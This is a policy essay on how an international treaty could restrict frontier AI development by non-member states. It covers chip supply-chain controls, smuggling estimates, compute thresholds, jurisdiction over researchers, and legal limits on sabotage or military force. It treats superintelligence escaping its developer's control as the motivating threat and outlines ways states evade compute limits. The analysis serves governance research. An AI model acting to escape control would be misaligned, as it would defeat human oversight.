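American security guarantees explain other cases less well. Britain and France built their own weapons despite being American allies. Neutral Sweden gave up its programme and joined the NPT. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs and joined in 1991 without any American promise to defend it. Inspections also gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were not building weapons, which an alliance with Washington could not provide. Guarantees probably mattered more than the treaty for several American allies, but this does not show that the treaty was unimportant elsewhere.

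An AI coalition could promise to defend its members against attacks that use AI. This might reassure a state that wants AI because it fears a rival, but it would do little for one that wants AI for economic growth. No ally can protect a country from a superintelligence that escapes its developer's control.

### The chip supply chain

The materials for frontier AI are in some ways easier to control than those for nuclear weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Scher and colleagues and the MIRI Technical Governance Team identify the main ones:

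| Stage | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, which designs the vast majority | United States |
| Machines that print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Making the processors | TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced ones | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |

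The MIRI team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if a coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. The members would not need to control every stage of production, because withholding any one of them can block it. But refusing to sell ASML's machines affects only future factories, and refusing to make processors does not affect the chips a country already has.

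The same concentration would give a state inside the supply chain great influence over the treaty. If the United States stayed out, for example, the Netherlands could in principle withhold ASML's machines, but those machines use a light source from California. Each government could stop the other's production, and the Dutch also rely on American military protection.

Taiwan raises a different problem, because most states do not recognize it and China would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

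### MIRI's export and production controls

MIRI's draft would require tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Inspectors would follow the processor and its memory through manufacture, testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's leading powers could also limit total production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

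The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorization and tracking |

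The draft controls chipmaking machines more strictly than chips, even among members, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep producing new ones. Otherwise, a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Non-parties could still rent chips in member states, where monitors would check that nobody used them for banned training. Scher and colleagues say members could withdraw this access too. Allowing rentals has an advantage for the coalition, because a hospital or bank in a non-party country has less reason to buy its own chips if it can rent computing power.

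### The sixteen-chip limit

Members would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The draft measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a common AI chip, so one newer chip may count as several. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most hobbyists would not reach the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose the number by calculating how long an unmonitored cluster would need to train a model. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second when running low-precision arithmetic at half their theoretical peak speed. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

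The limit binds only members, but it also indicates how little hardware in a non-party country the coalition can safely overlook. With 1,600 H100s, an outsider could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centers with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Members can search company records and question technicians at home, but in non-party countries they would depend on intelligence and on tracking the hardware they had sold.

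### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a less restrictive system. An International AI Agency would inspect how well governments regulate frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

It would begin with a registry in which every such chip had its own identification number. Later steps would add records of each change of owner, random audits and security features built into the chips. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

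Unlike MIRI's draft, the agreement would let certified states keep training frontier models under supervision. An ambitious government would therefore give up much less by joining, and it would gain access to the best chips. The condition for that access resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule more than Article III of the NPT, because it covers how a state regulates frontier AI as a whole, not just how it uses one shipment.

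Its main weakness is that a certificate affects only imports, so a state that could make good enough chips at home, or had already bought enough, could ignore the agency. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training in a joint project. Other governments might refuse to join because they suspected that the agreement was meant to protect that project's lead.

### American export controls since 2022

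No treaty yet restricts the trade in AI chips. The nearest thing is a set of American export controls, aimed mainly at China, that began in October 2022. Belfield calls them the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume governments can check how buyers use the chips, detect resale through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves don't give governments these abilities.

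American policy has also changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

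In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on chip sales to China. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then imposed its own limits on H20 imports. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, an outside laboratory must test every licensed shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users. A single government can easily change its controls, as the United States did with the H20. A treaty could make the rules more stable, but its members would have to agree before tightening them.

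The United States has since controlled finished models as well. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Such a control can keep a closed model's weights from a non-party, but it cannot recall a model already released for public download.

### Smuggling

Smugglers have moved enough chips to matter under almost any proposed cap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

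Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

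A coalition that stopped 99 percent of a flow the size of the median estimate would still let through 6,600 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions behind the sixteen-chip limit, a cluster of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two days, so the coalition could still fail to enforce MIRI's cap on a non-party.

Smuggled chips usually pass through other countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In October 2026, officers arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of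 Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Selling these chips is legal in China, so American investigators cannot expect help from Chinese police. The same would be true of any non-party. If China joined the treaty, it would have to stop the trade on its own territory, and smugglers would lose by far their largest known market.

### Renting chips in other countries

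Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that selling computing time through the cloud was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that it had restricted sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since 2023. But a Chinese company could still rent from a data center that someone else owned.

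BIS (2026) says a new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance (a measure of chip speed) of more than 12 million, or about 758 H100s at 15,840 each.

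Suppose a data center in Norway buys 5,000 H100s. If it plans to rent 1,000 of them to Chinese companies, it will provide 15.84 million units, and a supplier that knows this needs a licence. If it plans to rent them 700, the total is 11.09 million and this part of the rule does not apply. The operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips between two sites, because the rule adds up the totals for data centers that work together as a unified whole. It also covers a data center that changes customers after buying the chips.

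Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule separately requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The threshold would be much too high for MIRI's purposes, because a cluster of 757 H100s, just below the limit, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks. MIRI's draft deals with rented chips by monitoring what they do, whereas the American rule counts them. Counting is simpler, but it treats a Chinese company that runs a translation service like one that trains a new model. The American rule also depends on what the supplier knows, which gives customers a reason to hide their real owners. It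 is too early to tell how well the rule works.

### China's own chips

Denying a country chips gives it a reason to make its own, as India did with reactors. China is trying to replicate every stage of the chip supply chain. But according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American limits on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips on a large scale, and the software for Chinese chips is less reliable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

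A higher cost may deter a company that has to make a profit, but it is less likely to stop a government that believes its survival depends on AI. Few countries other than China could afford that cost, so China's membership is especially valuable to a coalition. If China joins, its factories come under monitoring; otherwise, it can supply itself and, eventually, other non-parties.

### How fast denial weakens

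A cap on training compute becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use a rate from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, estimates an improvement of about sixfold a year. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

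If a task needs C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs C/r^t. The time for the requirement to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 100, is

t = ln 100 / ln r

With r = 3 this is about 4.2 years, and with r = 6 about 2.6 years. At sixtyfold it would be little more than a year. Sixteen H100s, which need two years to do 10^24 operations, could then produce an equally capable model in much less time:

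| Years from now | Training time if the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours |

The MIRI team expects a non-party's chips to wear out or become obsolete if it cannot replace them. But these losses would not keep up with improvements in training algorithms. Suppose a non-party has 1,000 H100s and loses a quarter of them every year, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After four years it has 316 chips left, but each can do as much useful training as 81 could at the start, so together they can do as much as almost 26,000 of the original chips. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail each year to cancel out the threefold improvement.

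These figures depend on past trends continuing and holding for much smaller training runs, which is uncertain. Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's team estimated that the transformer design behind modern language models alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar breakthrough outside the coalition could make its thresholds obsolete with little warning.

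### What a halt in research would change

Progress might be much slower if members stopped the research that drives it. MIRI's draft bans work on more efficient training methods and forbids members to publish, teach or fund it anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, and many of them work in the United States and China. A laboratory in a non-party country would lose access to their new results, and with few chips it could run fewer experiments of its own.

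If the ban cut the rate outside the coalition from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take more than eleven years. The 1.5-fold rate is illustrative, since no government has tried to stop this kind of research. Outsiders would keep everything already published, and some researchers might move to join them.

AI could also do the research itself. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective against models that can automate the work. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it could take only a few. An outsider that obtained a copy could use it to find better training methods without a large data center.

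A developer could also evade the limits through distributed training, by connecting many small clusters that each fall below the monitoring threshold. Barnett suggests limiting each cluster's memory, lowering the threshold or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, but a non-party's providers would have no duty to cooperate. Of these changes, Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments cannot take away knowledge of a method as they can seize chips.

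### Whether partial membership is enough

The MIRI team argues that partial membership is "not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud. It concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel this advantage, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years.

That view looks optimistic under the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, one chip could do as much useful training after four years as about 1,300 could at the start, compared with 81 if they improve threefold. A coalition that controlled only the size of training runs would have to keep lowering its cap and finding smaller clusters.

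But those rates may not hold for a state that cannot buy chips. Developers need chips to test new algorithms as well as to train the final model, and the estimates cover years in which well-supplied companies did much of the research. A laboratory with 1,000 old chips might not improve its methods as fast. Withholding chips should slow both research and training, though nobody has measured by how much.

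The effect of withholding chips also depends on which countries stay out. A coalition that included the United States, China and the main suppliers could probably delay frontier AI for several years in a country with no chip industry and few imported chips, provided that the coalition also restricted research and nobody released a dangerous model for others to copy. Withholding chips from China would delay it much less. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it put 100,000 of them in one cluster and ran them at half their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, even if China could buy no more foreign chips.

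## Jurisdiction over companies and researchers

A country outside the treaty that has enough chips still needs engineers, investors and suppliers to build frontier AI, and many of them have ties to other countries. Treaty members can apply their own laws to these people and companies without that country's consent, but international law limits how far those laws can reach.

### Territory, nationality and effects

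Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and conduct, including the power to make rules and to enforce them. International law gives states considerable freedom to make rules about what happens abroad, but very little freedom to enforce them there.

To make a rule, a state needs some connection with what it regulates:

| Connection | What it covers | How member A could use it |
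|---|---|---|
| Territory | Anything that happens in the state, whoever does it | Stop a foreign company from training a model in A |
| Nationality | The state's citizens and companies, wherever they act | Forbid A's citizens to work on banned projects abroad |
| Effects | Conduct abroad, even by foreigners, that has substantial effects in the state | Penalize a foreign developer whose model shuts down A's power stations |

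According to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), states used to regulate mostly conduct on their own territory but increasingly regulate conduct abroad, partly because of travel and multinational companies.

Jurisdiction by effects is the most disputed kind. American courts developed it in the 1940s against foreign cartels that raised prices in the United States. Unlike a cartel, which affects prices quickly, a training run may have no effect abroad until someone uses the model. Member A could argue that the risk is itself an effect, but that reasoning would let every country regulate every other country's laboratories.

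In *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless a rule permits it, but that it may try a case about foreign events in its own courts. The case arose in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship in international waters and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected. The court sided with Turkey by its president's casting vote. Later treaties changed the result for ship collisions, but the ban on enforcement abroad remains.

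Governments usually consent to hand over suspects through extradition treaties. Most of these treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a non-party that allows large training runs would have no duty to hand over someone who conducted one. Agents who seize a suspect in another state without its consent violate its sovereignty, as Israel's agents did when they abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960. The UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation, but Israel kept Eichmann and tried him.

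### The International Criminal Court

The most heated dispute about a non-party's citizens concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The court has 125 member states, which do not include the United States, China or Russia.

Under Article 12 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the court can normally hear a case only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, or if the accused is a citizen of such a state. An American accused of torturing a prisoner in Afghanistan can therefore face the court, because Afghanistan is a member, even though the United States is not. The Coalition for the ICC's *United States* gives Poland, Lithuania and Romania as further examples from the court's Afghanistan investigation.

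American governments have long objected to jurisdiction over citizens of non-parties, and it came first in a list of US objections compiled by the Congressional Research Service (2006). The American lawyers Casey and Rivkin (2018) argue that it is illegal because it violates the equality of states, with one group imposing "an authority of their own manufacture" on the rest. The objection is strongest when the accused is a soldier or minister who carried out government policy, because the court then also judges that policy without the government's consent.

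Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that supports the court, replies that the statute places no obligations on non-parties, so the United States need not surrender suspects or hand over evidence. An American who commits a murder in France can already be tried there without US consent, and supporters of the ICC see no reason why France could not pass that power to an international court. Kenneth Roth, the group's former director, says the court "is not claiming jurisdiction over conduct in the United States" (The Irish Times, *Marco Rubio starts campaign to dismantle International Criminal Court*, 2026).

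The reply is convincing for private citizens but less so for leaders. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) decided in 2019 that heads of state have no such immunity before the ICC, but many governments dispute that ruling. Under an AI treaty, an engineer at a private company would have no immunity from a member state's courts, but a head of government who ordered a national project would be immune.

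The ICC's members accepted the American argument for one crime, aggression. When they gave the court power over it, they excluded citizens of states that have not joined the court, unless the Security Council refers the case.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Even if the ICC's members agreed, Article 12 would still leave a citizen of a non-party who worked at home outside the court's jurisdiction. The court has read "territory" broadly. In 2018 it ruled that it could consider the deportation of Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-party. That ruling relied on the victims having crossed into Bangladesh, a member, whereas a training run inside one country's data center involves no border crossing.

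### American sanctions on the court

The United States has responded to the International Criminal Court by sanctioning its officials. In June 2025 it sanctioned four judges, two of them for allowing an investigation of American forces in Afghanistan, according to JURIST's *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials* (2025). In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a Senegalese trial lawyer. In *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), the U.S. State Department accused them of pursuing officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction".

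On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. A temporary licence allows dealings with the court until 7 April 2027 (Jimenez Martinez 2026, *Regret Is Not a Defence*). The United States wants the court to try only citizens of its member states. Those states began their annual meeting on 30 November, and diplomats expected no agreement on reforms (van den Berg 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*).

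An AI agency that prosecuted a powerful non-party's citizens could expect similar treatment. But the sanctions also show how a state can pressure individuals without arresting them. They freeze people's American assets and cut them off from the US financial system, with which almost all international banks have close ties, according to The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer*. Washington did not need permission from Japan, Senegal or the Netherlands, because it was restricting access to its own banks and companies. A coalition that included the United States could do the same to AI researchers abroad. A coalition without the United States would have much less financial power, and its members' banks might have to obey American sanctions.

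### The EU AI Act and foreign providers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to any company that supplies an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers a foreign AI system if its output is used in the EU. For example, if a company in state C ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris, the act applies even though the software runs in C.

The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The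 Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026).

A provider can avoid most of this by leaving the EU market. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so the maximum fine is €300 million. If it earns €2 billion a year in the EU, leaving costs far more than the fine. If it earns only €200 million there, the fine would exceed a year's EU revenue, and leaving might be cheaper. After leaving, the company would still be liable for earlier breaches, and it would have to stop customers elsewhere from using its AI systems to produce output for the EU.

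If a company left the EU market, the EU would lose control over its new models. Even for companies that stay, the EU's AI Act does not ban large training runs, and it exempts military systems and most research before release. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own research may therefore have no obligations to the EU for that model, even if it sells other products there.

### MIRI's ban on helping prohibited research

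MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict the research itself. Under Article VIII, an international body would sort sensitive work into "Controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "Banned" research, which they must prevent. This work includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery would stay legal unless it also advances general capabilities.

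Members must not assist banned research either. Paragraph 4 lists several kinds of help, including these:

| Kind of help | Example involving a laboratory in non-party C |
|---|---|
| Funding | An investment fund in member A buys shares in the laboratory |
| Hosting | A cloud company in A runs the laboratory's experiments |
| Teaching | A professor from A trains its engineers |
| Publishing | A researcher in A posts a more efficient training method online |

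The list is long because a project can be split between countries. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each member involved would have to stop its own part.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team says these duties "travel with people" and apply to help given anywhere. Article VIII is less clear, because it requires each member to prevent banned research by anyone "within its jurisdiction", which a reluctant government could take to mean its territory. MIRI's draft could avoid this problem by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention clause that requires each party to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts its citizens commit anywhere.

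Under Article IX, each member needs an agency that explains the rules to researchers, punishes violations and handles accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track the jobs of people who used to do restricted work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But Scher and colleagues accept that it would be harder to detect a project based on a different approach to AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

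### Two researchers and a company

Suppose that member A bans this research for its citizens everywhere, while non-party C allows it.

State A can make it a crime for its citizens to work at a laboratory in C. It cannot arrest them in C, but it can freeze their assets at home and wait for them to return or visit a country that will extradite them. The United States already uses nationality in a similar way. In October 2022 it barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production at certain Chinese factories without a licence, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Such a rule works best on people who want to go home, and is weaker against a researcher who settles in C for good and takes its citizenship.

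A citizen of C who visits A for a conference must obey A's law while there, so A can stop them from teaching a banned method. Arresting them for work they did legally in C is much harder to justify, because A would have to base its jurisdiction on the work's effects, which may not have happened yet. An arrest would also invite retaliation. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, on an American fraud charge. Within days China detained two Canadians and held them until the day Meng flew home in 2021. Refusing the researcher a visa would be safer, though A would lose the chance to question them.

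If a company in C had no customers, offices or assets abroad, A could fine it on the basis of effects but could not collect the money. European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. When the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. The coalition could still enforce its rules against anyone in member states who worked for the company in C, invested in it or sold it chips. If the company relied entirely on people, money and hardware in C, A's law would have almost no effect on it.

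### Freedom to move and to do research

Restrictions on researchers may conflict with human rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country and to share information across borders, although governments may limit both when necessary for purposes such as national security. A companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights requires its parties to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The United States has ratified only the first treaty, and China only the second.

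A law against specific work is easier to defend than one that keeps people in a country because of what they know. MIRI's draft contains no general ban on emigration, and the MIRI team speaks of discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states". But a government that tracks researchers' jobs and interviews them about their work could use the same system against its critics.

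Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that without this restriction, better training methods would eventually force governments to monitor home computers, which would intrude on far more people. The argument is strong if a halt is necessary, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

They also point to existing American law. Information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can require an export licence. These precedents have weaknesses. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rule violates free speech. Nuclear secrets also began in government laboratories,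 while companies and universities already know much of what the AI ban would cover.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad. The MIRI team proposes paid positions in safer research, which would also make it more expensive for a non-party to recruit these people. Some evidence suggests that such programmes help. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing to go.

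A coalition of large economies could afford to pay all 5,000 researchers at the top companies $1 million each per year, a total of $5 billion a year. Modest grants made a large difference to many Soviet scientists because they had lost most of their income. Leading AI researchers, however, are already rich, and some would move to a non-party to continue their work, however much the coalition paid them to stop.

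## Sabotage and military force against non-parties

A non-party with its own chips, money and researchers could keep building frontier AI despite the coalition's restrictions on its trade and its engineers' travel. If members believed the project might kill everyone, their only remaining options would be sabotage and military force. MIRI's draft treaty provides for both, but its legal basis is weak. Attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran also suggest that bombing can destroy a known facility without determining what the government does next.

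### What Article XII allows

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues calls these measures Protective Actions. A member may take them against any state or group, whether a party or a non-party, if it has "credible evidence" that the target is working towards superintelligence or is about to start.

Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members should use them only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members first try trade restrictions or sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, members may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize its chips, or use military force to destroy its hardware and disable its facilities.

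The draft requires attackers to spare civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use an attack to annex territory, change a government or take resources. They must publicly identify the target and state what would end the attack, and they must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone.

Each member decides for itself whether to attack. The Executive Council can recommend action, but it reviews an attack only afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council acts unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The draft gives non-parties no such procedure, although they could also be attacked.

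The trigger also has a drafting problem. It refers to activities "in violation of" the draft's own articles, but a state that never joined cannot violate them. Negotiators could fix this by describing the dangerous activity instead, but they would still need a legal ground for the attack.

Scher and colleagues put the threat in writing because they think the treaty depends on deterrence, and a government that knows what would provoke an attack can avoid provoking one. MIRI says the draft is meant to prevent military conflict by giving governments alternatives, such as inspections and a way to settle disputes.

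### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to restrain AI projects even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it may lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished. If every state expects this, none has much reason to push ahead.

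The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first identify targets. Insiders or hackers would then secretly sabotage the training, for example by corrupting the data. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at the data center. In the worst case, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are "likely unnecessary" because the earlier steps should work. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

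MAIM needs far less diplomacy than MIRI's draft, and it does not distinguish between parties and non-parties. But it would be mutual only among states that can sabotage one another. A small non-party could do little to American or Chinese data centers, so for that state MAIM would amount to Article XII without the written limits.

MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate the risk of war as high in such a world and low under an agreed halt. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would have only missiles left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that MAIM works only among rational actors, so they want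 to keep AI chips away from "rogue regimes".

### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. A country does not lose this protection by staying out of an AI treaty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be, so a coalition could breach the Charter merely by announcing that it will bomb any large data center outside its control.

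Force is lawful if the Security Council authorizes it, if the state concerned consents, or in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states that use it to report to the Council immediately. MIRI's Article XII relies on this right and adds that, because of the scale and speed of the danger, self-defence may require members to act before anyone builds a superintelligence.

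Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about when a state may strike first. Some read Article 51 literally and say a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept force against an imminent attack. They usually cite an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a much wider right to act against threats before they had fully formed, but few governments agreed. A UN panel reported in 2004 that a state could act alone against an imminent attack but should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

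American and British government lawyers have since argued that imminence depends partly on whether a state has one last chance to stop an attack. This version of imminence suits an AI coalition best, since nobody may be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists. But it still requires an attack, and state C is not planning one if it wants a superintelligence to cure diseases. That is true even if the coalition fears that C will lose control of the system, however many people the accident might kill. The coalition would have a better case if C meant to use the system against its neighbours, but it would need evidence of that plan.

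International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent danger, a defence called necessity. Necessity would describe the coalition's motive more accurately than self-defence does. But the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility exclude the defence for breaches of peremptory rules, which include the ban on aggression.

A government that expected to be destroyed might attack anyway and ask other states for forgiveness afterward. That prediction is realistic, but it does not create a legal right that negotiators can write into a treaty.

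### Why members cannot license an attack on an outsider

Under Article XII, parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or take reprisals for it. Suppose party A bombs a data center in non-party C as a proper Protective Action. Party B has promised not to punish A, but C has made no such promise, so it can defend itself, ask an ally for help and demand compensation. A treaty between A and B cannot remove C's legal protection against attack, for the same reason that it cannot impose a compute cap on C.

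A and B also could not rely on their treaty against the Charter, which prevails over other agreements under Article 103. If the treaty permitted aggression, it would also conflict with a peremptory rule and be void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention. MIRI could avoid that conflict by limiting Article XII to force that the Charter already allows, but the article would then give members no new right to attack anyone.

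A former party is a harder case, because it accepted Article XII when it joined. States can consent to foreign military action on their territory, as many have done by inviting in an ally's troops. But lawyers dispute whether a government can consent years in advance to an attack that it opposes at the time.

### Countermeasures and secret sabotage

A state injured by another state's breach of international law may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the other state comply. The commission's 2001 articles require the injured state to ask for compliance first, keep its response proportionate and, as far as possible, choose reversible steps. Countermeasures may not involve force.

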